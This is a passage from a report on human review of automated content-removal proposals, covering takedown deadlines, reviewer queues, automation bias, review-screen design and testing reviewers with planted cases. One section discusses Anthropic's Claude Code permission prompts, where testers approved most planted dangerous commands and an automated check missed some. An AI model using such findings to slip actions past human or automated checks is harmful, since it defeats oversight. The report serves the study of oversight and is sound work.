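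The proof behind the corrected rule and the main simulation both assume that each extra hour of waiting does more harm than the last. That fits a complaint about an account closure, where the owner loses more customers as the days pass, but not a post whose audience has mostly gone.

### Legal deadlines

The law sets a time limit for some cases. Most of these limits start when an authority issues an order or a person complains, not when a classifier proposes a removal.

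| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Can a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Order from a national authority | 1 hour | Only a quick check, with staff on duty day and night |
| India, sensitive content | Complaint about nudity, sexual images, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours | Yes, with a priority queue and constant cover |
| India, unlawful content | Order from a court or authorised agency | 3 hours | Yes for checking the order, often not for a full legal review |
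| India, other specified complaints | Complaint | 36 hours | Yes |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | Yes |

India amended its content takedown deadlines on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February (Bar and Bench, 2026). The previous limits were 24 hours for sensitive content, 36 for orders and 72 for other complaints (Outlook India, *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours*). A platform that misses the deadlines can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post (The Indian Express, *New IT rules*).

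The American limit leaves the most room for judgement. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a request must be signed, help the platform find the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) warns that whether an image qualifies can still be "highly fact-specific or legally uncertain", for example because the law excludes images that the person had voluntarily shown in public.

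A reviewer can usually consider an image within 48 hours, but the fine of up to $53,088 per violation gives a platform a strong reason to remove it when in doubt. The platform must also look for copies. An attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, advises in National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026) that platforms must remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours.

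A two-hour limit is harder to meet, though not necessarily because of the queue. The queue would make the 16 reviewers miss the limit only if about 1,920 cases were ahead of a complaint, and a backlog that size would take a surge of nearly 11 hours to build up. If 50 of the 950 hourly cases were complaints of this kind, the team could review them first, with almost no wait. The platform would still need a reviewer on duty who reads the right language.

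Under the three-hour limit, even a brief human check of an order can be useful. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* reports that a police superintendent asked Meta to disable a news company's Facebook page, which became unavailable in India on 21 August 2026. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set the block aside on 5 October, partly because the rules require a higher-ranking officer to send such a notice. A trained reviewer could have checked the officer's rank in minutes, though judging whether the page had broken the law would have taken much longer.

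India also requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and restrict copies of content they took down after official orders. NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026) covers a court challenge by LiveLaw, a legal news company. Meta restricted three of LiveLaw's Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, two of them within 15 minutes of upload. An opposition party official has gone to court over the rule too. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, links the rule to a surge in restrictions. Both cases are undecided.

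Meta's count of content restricted in India under local law rose from just over 41,000 in the second half of 2025 to over 5.4 million in the first half of 2026, or about 30,000 items a day. At a minute each, checking them all would take about 62 eight-hour shifts a day, so the volume alone doesn't rule out human approval at a company of Meta's size. But a minute would be too short for a political video, and it would be more efficient to check each stored copy once, as with Meta's image banks.

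### Small language teams and published figures

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the European Union, to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. All but the smallest platforms must also publish the median time they take to decide complaints. Meta's median of 0.9 hours covers complaints made after a removal, so it does not measure how long proposed removals wait and is not comparable to the days that posts once spent in cross-check. The median would also still be 0.9 hours if the slowest tenth of complaints took a week.

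Headcounts by language are more useful than the total for judging a gate, because a reviewer who reads only German can't help with a backlog in Maltese. Cases wait longer for small teams, even when those teams are no busier than large ones. In the table above, a case waits 14 seconds on average for a team of 18 reviewers who are busy 88% of the time. It waits about seven minutes for a single reviewer who is equally busy, because nobody else can take the next case while she reads.

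That calculation also assumes that she is always on duty. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, and at least five once holidays and illness are included. If a platform lists three moderators for a language, a case that arrives in the evening may wait until morning. The platform then cannot meet a one-hour or two-hour limit for part of every week unless it uses translation or lets software decide.

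### Two false economies

A platform can shorten long waits without hiring by giving reviewers less time for each case. If the 16 reviewers spent 50 seconds on a case instead of 60, they could handle 1,152 an hour, enough to absorb the surge to 1,140 without a backlog. Reaching the same capacity at the old pace would take just over three more reviewers.

The saving disappears if the faster pace causes even slightly more mistakes. With the earlier costs of 1 for a one-minute review and 10 for a mistake, the extra reviewers would cost 192 units an hour. A rise of about two percentage points in the error rate on 950 cases would cost the same, and a rise from 10% to 15% would cost 475 units an hour.

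Hurried reviewers may also send more of the cases they can't settle to a second review, which puts those cases back in a queue. If they sent one case in five, 950 new cases an hour would create 1,140 reviews an hour, and the team would again be busy 99% of the time, as it was before the change. A platform that shortens reading time should therefore count reviews per final decision as well as decisions per hour.

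Changing the routing rule so that fewer cases wait can also shorten the queue, but it can leave more violations up. Suppose the hypothetical network raises its lower threshold from 0.80 to 0.84, which keeps 190 cases an hour out of the queue. If the scores are calibrated, about 82% of those posts break a rule, so the network leaves up about 156 violations an hour that a reviewer would have seen. The average wait falls, but the queue's statistics omit these posts because they never enter it.

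Raising the threshold for review can be sensible during a surge. With 16 reviewers, one extra case at the start of the riot keeps the queue one case longer for about 76 hours, which adds about 76 hours to the combined waiting time of the cases behind it. With 18 reviewers, it adds about six hours. Keeping the least urgent cases out during the four-hour surge can therefore do more good than reviewing them, provided that the threshold goes back down afterwards. If it stays up for months, the network's waiting times no longer reflect its shortage of reviewers.

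The network could instead lower its upper threshold and let software remove more posts without review. If this took 190 cases an hour out of the queue, with an average score of 0.94, software would wrongly remove about 11 posts an hour, or more than 270 a day. Depending on the rule, that may be better than leaving up 156 violations an hour. For graphic war photographs, it would remove the posts that the gate was meant to protect.

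## Why reviewers approve what the system proposes

A reviewer who approves 98% of the removals that the software proposes may be reading every post carefully and finding that the software is nearly always right, or she may be clicking "approve" without reading and rejecting one case in fifty so that her figures look normal. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 proposals are correct. A careful reviewer and a careless one could both approve 980, but the careful one would catch all 20 mistakes, while the careless one would reject 20 proposals at random and catch, on average, fewer than one mistake.

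A reviewer's approval rate is more informative if the platform knows how accurate the proposals were before review. If only 900 of 1,000 proposals were correct, a reviewer who approved 980 caught at most 20 of the 100 mistakes. The platform still can't tell from the rate why she approved the rest. She may trust the software too much, have too little time, or know that her manager dislikes rejections.

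### Automation bias

People tend to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms of this automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows advice that the available evidence contradicts. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the removal of the bus post even though its text shows that the author condemns the slur. Police officers in London made the same kind of error when they checked matches from a live facial recognition system. According to research that Green cites, they judged the matches correct at three times the actual rate.

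People may agree with a system because it is right, so a better test of bias is whether they do worse when its advice is wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

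Raters who label text do work that is closer to content review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged sentences with help from a model. The researchers looked at examples where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the sort of case a routing rule would send to a person. The model was right on 60% of these examples and unaided raters on 69.3%, so the raters had good reason to trust their own judgment. But when they saw the model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the examples it had got wrong than without help. Showing them the model's confidence as well did not remove the effect.

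*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for 122 items on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two candidate answers did much better than unaided people when the model was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong.

### Written reasons

To reduce automation bias, a platform might have the software explain each proposal so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. In a Harvard Business School working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) tested how such explanations affect agreement. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries in a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme for social ventures. Of these, 72 were experts connected with the programme and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a recommendation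 from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

The table shows how often evaluators made the choice that GPT-4 recommended, or would have recommended if they had seen its advice. (The two middle rows are calculated from the paper's regression results.)

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
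|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on criteria of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Recommendations alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points. Adding rationales raised it by only two more points overall, and their effect was clear only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. Experts and non-experts responded similarly to these rejections.

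If the result carries over to content review, a written rationale may influence reviewers most on questions of interpretation, such as whether an author is condemning a slur. That would be a problem for approval gates, because these are the questions on which the platform most needs independent judgement.

More agreement did not necessarily mean more mistakes. The entries had no right answers, and Lane and colleagues had set GPT-4 to be strict, so it passed 42% of them while people working alone passed 68%. When outside judges rated the entries, the evaluators who had seen bare recommendations had picked better ones than either of the other groups. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone, but that rationales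 again did not improve on bare recommendations.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in medical diagnosis, where there are right answers. In it, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average gain was about 3.3 points, but that figure is misleading for an approval gate. A gate is useful only when the proposed removal is wrong, because the software would have made the correct removals without a reviewer. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the explanations made the students less accurate.

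Reviewers may approve what the system proposes partly because they read its explanation instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice on a shift plan. When the screen showed explanations, participants looked more at those and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more of the advice, so their approval rate would not have revealed this change in attention.

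People may also neglect knowledge that the software lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers and were shown none, a little or a lot of the AI's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised their trust in the AI and made them less likely to use their own knowledge. Similarly, a Colombian reviewer who knows what "bolillo" means on a cartoon about the police could disregard that knowledge after reading a confidently worded paragraph linking the picture to a criminal organisation.

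### Mistakes too rare to look for

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, so each prompt is a small approval gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are willing to say no. But most commands are routine, and a user may reject a plan because she wants the work done differently, so the higher approval rate for commands doesn't prove that people ignore the prompts.

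Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks, and once in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, but someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

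The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures when it replaced most of these prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six. If they had reviewed everything the check let through and behaved the same way, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

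Better software can make this problem worse. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee an AI system as it becomes more reliable. As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading a post carefully at 10 cents, and the platform pays her a bonus for each mistake she catches. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the bonus has to exceed $1 to make careful reading worthwhile. If a better classifier reduces that to one in 200, the bonus has to exceed $20.

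### Quotas and seconds per case

Social media moderators often have to judge flagged material within seconds, according to the EDPS. When a quota leaves too little time to read every case properly, a reviewer can read some properly only by skipping others. Suppose a proper reading takes a minute, approving a case unread takes five seconds, and the platform raises the quota from 60 cases an hour to 90. The reviewer can then read about 57 cases and must approve the other 33 unread. Her average time per case falls to 40 seconds, which looks like faster reading even though more than a third of the cases go unread.

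Targets had a similar effect in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and the differences often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but internal targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and investigators found that many staff processed notices without proper review.

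A high volume of cases can lead to the same behaviour without a formal quota. In 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants, and it reported its findings in *Meaningful human involvement*. It frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. Most of the employers nonetheless believed that the software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand.

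In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button.

The ICO gives no figures for how common this was or how many good candidates lost out. Applicants whom a manager skips because of their low scores get no human judgement, though skipping them may be a good use of her time if the scores are accurate. Her average review time would not reveal the skipping, because she spends real time on the other applicants. A content reviewer who reads posts with middling scores carefully, but approves the removal of the highest-scoring posts with little scrutiny, would also look diligent on average.

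### One click to approve, a reason to reject

Each proposed removal comes with the rule the post supposedly breaks, so a reviewer can approve it without a reason of her own. Approval might take one click, while rejection might take 40 seconds because she has to choose a reason and write a sentence. At a pace of one case a minute, each rejection would use two thirds of the time she has for another case, so approval is the easier choice when she is unsure.

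The evidence that reviewers approve proposals to save effort is mostly indirect. In the Harvard experiment, evaluators had to select a failed criterion only when they rejected an entry. GPT-4's recommendations supplied that criterion, and people who saw them were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Some of that increase may have come from the saved effort, though Lane and colleagues did not test this.

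Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have avoided permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. Content reviewers can't turn off the approval step, but they can approve more quickly.

### No authority to disagree

A reviewer may notice a mistake and approve the removal anyway. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. A reviewer risks more by rejecting a proposed removal than by approving it, because if the post later causes harm, the decision to keep it was hers alone, while she can blame the software for a mistaken removal.

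Reviewers sometimes approve a system's proposals because their managers forbid them to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change a category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In a record of those decisions, advisers would appear to agree with the algorithm even in cases where they had no real choice.

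Reviewers can also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The EDPS reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals. Some participants saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system without that protection. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A moderator who believes her company cares more about reducing violations than about avoiding wrongful removals would have a similar reason to approve a proposed removal.

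### Skill that fades

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automation can make the remaining human work harder while the skills for it deteriorate. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks that proved too difficult to automate. They then expect those people to monitor a system they installed because it does the job better than a person.

It is unclear how well Bainbridge's argument applies to content review. A reviewer who sees only disputed uses of a slur may gradually lose her sense of how people ordinarily use the word, especially if she no longer lives where they speak that way. But she also gets more practice with difficult cases than someone who spends most of the day on spam. Bainbridge was writing about people who supervise automatic control systems, and a platform can't tell from her argument how quickly a moderator's judgement would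 decline, if at all.

Keeping reviewers' skills fresh would not solve the problem of deference. The radiologists and the MIT Solve experts were skilled and still followed the software. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Green's argument and the EDPS's list

Green concludes from evidence of this kind that many rules on human oversight do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that people keep their discretion, and others ask for "meaningful" oversight. He objects first that most research suggests people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions with a token reviewer. People with discretion often use it badly. For instance,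 American judges frequently overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to higher rates of detention. Several of the policies rely on explanations to make oversight meaningful, but explanations can increase trust in bad advice.

Green's second objection is that if people can't catch the errors, requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the algorithm to junior staff with little power over it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

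The EDPS covers much of the same ground with a list of twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken. Eight of them concern the human part of the arrangement:

- Automation doesn't influence human judgement.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- They have suitable tools for overriding the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
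- Operators know what to do.
- They are able to do it.
- Their intentions fit the role.

The other four assumptions are that a system will operate only under the conditions its designers expected, that it will hand unusual cases to a person, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The assumption about unusual cases matters a great deal for routing. If the classifier's mistaken score for the bus post had been 0.99 instead of 0.87, the software would have removed the post at once, without a reviewer seeing it.

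The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a failure, so its list shows what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the examples fit poorly. Under the heading of authority, it cites an advisory group that had no power over the algorithm England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. That is a different problem from a caseworker being unable to change an individual result. But the EDPS is less pessimistic than Green and thinks oversight can work if reviewers have a way to intervene, enough information, real authority and the right intentions.

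### Cross-check as a test

Reviewers can disagree with an earlier decision. In Meta's cross-check programme, they overturned decisions at high rates, reaching 90% at times. Several of the causes above were absent there. The ranked route prioritised doubtful cases, so mistakes were common enough to be worth looking for. The reviewers also had the authority to keep a post up, and Meta wanted them to reverse many decisions.

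That counts against the claim that people can't oversee automated decisions, but it doesn't refute Green, who argues that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. It is unclear how many of cross-check's reversals were right. Reversals on the list route could also suit the company, such as by sparing a valuable advertiser, and the Joint Research Centre's experiments suggest that employees tend to favour their employer's interests. Some reviewers may have been deferring to the account holder instead of the software.

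The Colombian police cartoon is a better test of accuracy because it broke no rule, and reviewers restored it in 98% of appeals. But those reviewers knew that someone had disputed the removal, while a reviewer at an approval gate usually sees only the proposal.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people don't simply defer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts issue against parties who fail to respond to a claim. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes.

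Green's first objection is therefore too broad for content review. Reviewers can catch mistakes when the platform sends them doubtful cases and lets them decide. But a platform that sends them every proposal can't expect overturn rates like those in cross-check. If 90% of its proposals are correct, perfect reviewers would overturn only 10% and would have to stay alert through nine correct proposals for each mistake.

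His second objection applies even when reviewers do their jobs well. Meta could have cited the successful appeals over the cartoon as proof that human oversight was working, even while the cartoon stayed in its matching bank.

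## Designing the review and testing whether reviewers judge

A reviewer can catch a mistaken proposal only if the evidence against it is on her screen. The screen's layout also affects whether she looks at the evidence before accepting the software's conclusion.

### What the case file should contain

The case file is everything the platform shows the reviewer about one proposed removal. For the bus post, it has to include the whole text, because the author condemns the slur only after she has spelled it out. The reviewer would also need the message the post answered if it were a reply, or the caption if it were a picture.

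When a post is in another language, reviewers should see the original next to any translation, with the author's country and a note on local usage. Translating "bolillo" as "bread roll" would have made the Colombian police cartoon meaningless. The note should explain the word without giving an opinion on the post. In cross-check, such notes came from a team that had already judged the post a violation.

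The file should quote the rule that the post supposedly breaks, including its exceptions. A reviewer who sees only "no slurs" has less reason to ask whether the author is quoting one. The software should also point to the passage or video frame at issue, because a reviewer with one minute can't watch a 20-minute video. But a highlighted slur draws attention away from the rest of the post, so it is safer to show short posts without highlighting at first and add it a moment later.

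Account history belongs in the review file only when the rule depends on it, as with spam or a pattern of scam messages. An author's past violations don't help a reviewer decide whether a post quotes a slur or uses it as an attack, and they could easily make the reviewer more suspicious.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows what happens when the central evidence is missing. The centre, an independent body in Dublin, hears users' disputes with platforms under the Digital Services Act. When a user disputes a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It had more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but by the end of March 2026 it had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. Some platforms sent only the user's short profile biography, which the centre calls "of little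 use".

Reviewers sometimes can't judge a case, for example because a video won't load or the message above a reply has disappeared. They need a third button for these cases. Without it, they have to guess, and approval is usually the easier guess.

### When to show the software's verdict

Most review screens could show the software's verdict from the start, show it after the reviewer has answered, or never show it. Showing it from the start is fastest, but reviewers tend to follow it even when it is wrong, as the radiologists did when reading mammograms.

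Hiding the verdict protects reviewers' independence, but it also prevents them from using the verdict when it is right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposed removals are correct. Reviewers who see the verdict wrongly reject 18 of the correct proposals and catch 50 of the 100 mistakes, while reviewers who don't see it wrongly reject 72 and catch 80. If a missed violation and a wrongful removal each cause 10 units of harm, showing the verdict is better, with a total of 680 units against 920. If a wrongful removal instead causes 30 units, as it might for a war photograph, and a missed violation still causes 10, hiding the verdict is better, with 1,320 units against 1,680.

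Hiding the software's verdict from reviewers at an approval gate is hard, because they know the software proposed removing every post in the queue. To hide it, the platform would have to mix in posts that the software did not flag. If one post in three were unflagged, reviewers would have 50% more work, so a platform could probably do this only for a sample of cases or for a few sensitive rules.

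If the reviewer answers before seeing the verdict, she can still correct a careless mistake afterward, and the platform learns how often the verdict changes her answer. Suppose reviewers reject 70 of 100 mistaken proposals at first but keep to that answer in only 50 after seeing the verdict. The verdict has led them to abandon 20 correct answers. But if the extra step adds ten seconds to a one-minute review, a team that receives 950 cases an hour needs at least 19 reviewers instead of 16. Reviewers can also defeat the step by entering "remove" every time, knowing that it will match the software's verdict.

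The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the advice is indirect. The Harvard experiment with GPT-4 is more relevant to hiding advice than to delaying it. The EDPS recommends designing the interface to encourage operators to think critically, and asking for their answer first is one plausible way to do that.

### Explanations and equal effort

The EDPS also recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale, although it lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a mistaken assumption. The two positions are compatible if the reviewer can check the rationale. A rationale such as "slur in the second sentence" shows her where to find the evidence. If she is given a paragraph arguing that the author means to degrade a group, she can decide without reading the post. In the Harvard experiment, written rationales had their clearest effect on matters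 of opinion.

A platform should therefore show the rule and the passage for every case, and withhold any longer argument until the reviewer has answered. Presenting the case for both answers doesn't solve the problem, since seeing two candidate answers did not meaningfully help raters when the model was wrong. A confidence score doesn't solve it either, because a reviewer who sees 0.87 beside the bus post has one more reason to approve its removal.

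Approving and rejecting a removal should take the same effort. The reviewer could click on the words that break the rule to approve, or on the words that qualify the post for an exception to reject. Neither button should be preselected. If this adds five seconds to each of 950 approvals and cuts each of 50 rejections from 40 seconds to 10, reviewing all 1,000 cases takes about 54 minutes longer. How much this would help is uncertain.

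### Why accuracy hides rubber-stamping

A platform that changes its review screen needs to know whether reviewers now catch more mistakes. Accuracy, the share of all cases they decide correctly, is a poor measure of this. In the table, 950 of 1,000 proposals are right and 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Right proposals approved | Wrong proposals caught | Accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 950 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |
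| Careful | 931 | 40 | 97.1% | 80% |
| Careful but too suspicious | 855 | 40 | 89.5% | 80% |
| Rejects one case in ten at random | 855 | 5 | 86.0% | 10% |

The careful reviewer is only about two percentage points more accurate than someone who approves every proposal without reading the post. Their catch rates, meaning the share of wrong proposals each one rejects, differ much more, at 80% and 0%. Ranking reviewers by accuracy would even put the person who approves everything above the suspicious reviewer, who saves 40 innocent posts.

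The catch rate can also mislead. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%, so the platform also has to count how many right proposals each reviewer rejects. Someone who rejects at random would reject right and wrong proposals at the same rate. The careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong proposals and 2% of the right ones, so she can tell them apart.

Measuring the catch rate is difficult because the platform doesn't know which proposals are wrong. If it did, it would not need the reviewer.

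### Planted test cases

The most direct way to test whether reviewers judge is to plant cases with known answers in the queue. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. At a content gate, a test case could be a proposal to remove an innocent post. The removal software must recognise the test and do nothing if the reviewer approves, but nothing on her screen should identify it as a test.

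If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 69%. That is precise enough to show that a team is not rubber-stamping everything, but not to detect a small improvement. For one reviewer who catches 12 of 20, the interval is 39% to 78%. If 50 reviewers all had a true catch rate of 60% and each faced 20 planted errors, about three would catch eight or fewer by chance.

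More tests give better estimates but take up reviewers' time. A reviewer who decides 420 cases a day, with one planted error in every 100 cases, needs about 24 working days to see 100 planted errors. A platform can pool results across a team to get an estimate sooner, but should wait for more data before it judges individuals.

Airports have long used this method. Many have threat image projection, a system that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Because real weapons are rare, the planted images also keep officers in practice. Some countries require the system, and airports use it to find officers who miss too many of the images.

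*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* reports two studies of when threat image projection data can fairly measure one screener's performance. It strongly recommends combining results until the sample is large enough and building a large library of images representing the items screeners should detect. The analysis should also account for what makes an item hard to detect, such as its angle and how cluttered the bag is.

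An unrepresentative library of test cases would be just as misleading for content review. Suppose half of a platform's real mistakes are quoted slurs, of which reviewers catch 80%, and half involve local slang, of which they catch 30%. Their true catch rate is 55%. If nine in ten test cases are quoted slurs, the test will show a catch rate of 75%. This bias is hard to avoid because experts disagree about posts more than about whether a suitcase contains a gun, and the posts they agree on, which are the ones a test needs, tend to be easier.

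Planted cases can also show when attention declines. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, detection of planted images at airport checkpoints fell by 2% after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. Content reviewers may not tire at the same rate, since they read separate posts instead of watching a stream of bags. To find out, a platform could spread planted errors across the shift, but it would need nearly 400 in each of two periods to have a good chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%.

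Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Officers who rated one sample of planted X-ray images saw signs of editing in 24% of them. In other research, such signs appeared in about one image in six and had only a small effect on detection. In a review queue, the signs might be an old date, an account with no friends, or a post that a colleague has already mentioned. Reviewers who spot these signs can reject the tests and approve everything else unread.

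Real mistakes that the platform has already corrected make more convincing tests than invented posts, as long as it updates the details and retires each one after a few uses. The platform should also plant correct proposals with the same telltale features, so that rejecting anything that looks like a test lowers a reviewer's score.

### Blind second review and unaided samples

Planted cases measure performance on mistakes that the platform knows how to find. To find other mistakes, a second person can judge a sample of ordinary cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample has to include approvals as well as rejections, because the errors the first reviewer missed are among the approvals.

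This takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. The careful reviewer in the table rejects 59 proposals, 40 of them rightly, and approves 941, ten of them wrongly. Suppose the platform checks all 59 rejections and a sample of 200 approvals, and finds two wrong approvals. The total among all 941 could plausibly be from 3 to 34, which puts her catch rate between about 54% and 94%.

The second reviewer makes mistakes too. If she misjudges 2% of correct approvals, she will wrongly report about four errors in that sample, twice the number of real ones. A third person, with more time and expertise, should therefore settle the disagreements. Friendly colleagues can also spoil the test by agreeing on how to treat doubtful posts, though random assignment makes this harder.

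An unaided sample measures how much the software's verdict influences reviewers. The platform randomly selects some proposals, mixes them with unflagged posts, and sends them to reviewers without the verdict. It then compares the results with ordinary review. Suppose reviewers reject 90 of 1,000 proposals without the verdict and 30 of 1,000 with it. Seeing the verdict then lowers the rejection rate by six percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly four to eight.

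Experts still have to check which of those rejections were right, because seeing the verdict may have helped reviewers avoid mistakes. The comparison also applies to the group, not to any one reviewer's cases. Its main weakness is that a screen without a verdict looks different, so reviewers may realise the platform is measuring them and take more care than usual, which could account for part of the six-point difference. Planting errors on the ordinary screen can help separate this effect from the effect of hiding the verdict.

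Any of these tests is easier to manipulate if the platform decides afterwards what counts as a good result. The ICO expects organisations to set out the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. It also suggests a fallback, such as manual processing, for when results drop below an acceptable level. If a gate has a low catch rate, sending more cases to the same reviewers would not help, so the fallback might be to stop proposing removals under the affected rule until the platform has fixed the problem.

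### Majority votes and shared mistakes

When one reviewer may not be enough, Meta's Dynamic Multi Review system sends a case that has already been decided to more reviewers, and closes it when a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how fast the post is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could do, for example through sexual exploitation. Meta's description includes no figures on how much the votes improve accuracy.

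A majority vote helps only if each reviewer is more likely than not to get the case right. If three reviewers each independently catch 80% of mistaken proposals, a majority of them catches about 90%. If each catches only 30%, because all three mostly approve without reading, the majority catches about 22%, fewer than one reviewer alone would, because two of them must notice a mistake to stop the removal.

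A different voting rule would suit inattentive reviewers better. If one rejection out of three is enough to stop a removal, reviewers who each catch 30% of the mistakes will together catch about 66%. But more violations will also stay up. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of correct proposals, the three together will reject almost 6%.

Majority voting can't correct a mistake that every reviewer makes. Suppose that 20 of 100 mistaken proposals depend on a slang word that nobody on the team knows, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the other 80. One reviewer catches 72 mistakes, and a majority of three catches about 78. Adding more of these reviewers can never raise the total above 80, but somebody who knew the word could catch the other 20.

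Planted cases can show whether reviewers make independent mistakes or the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 20 of the same 100 planted errors and their mistakes are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they have 15 in common, their mistakes are mostly shared, and the platform would gain more from better context or a reviewer with different knowledge than from a third vote.

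### Reversals on appeal

Appeals provide a check from outside the review team, and the results can look alarming. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (November 2026) reports that between October 2025 and September 2026 the centre overturned 74% of the platform decisions whose content it could review, compared with 59% in its previous report.

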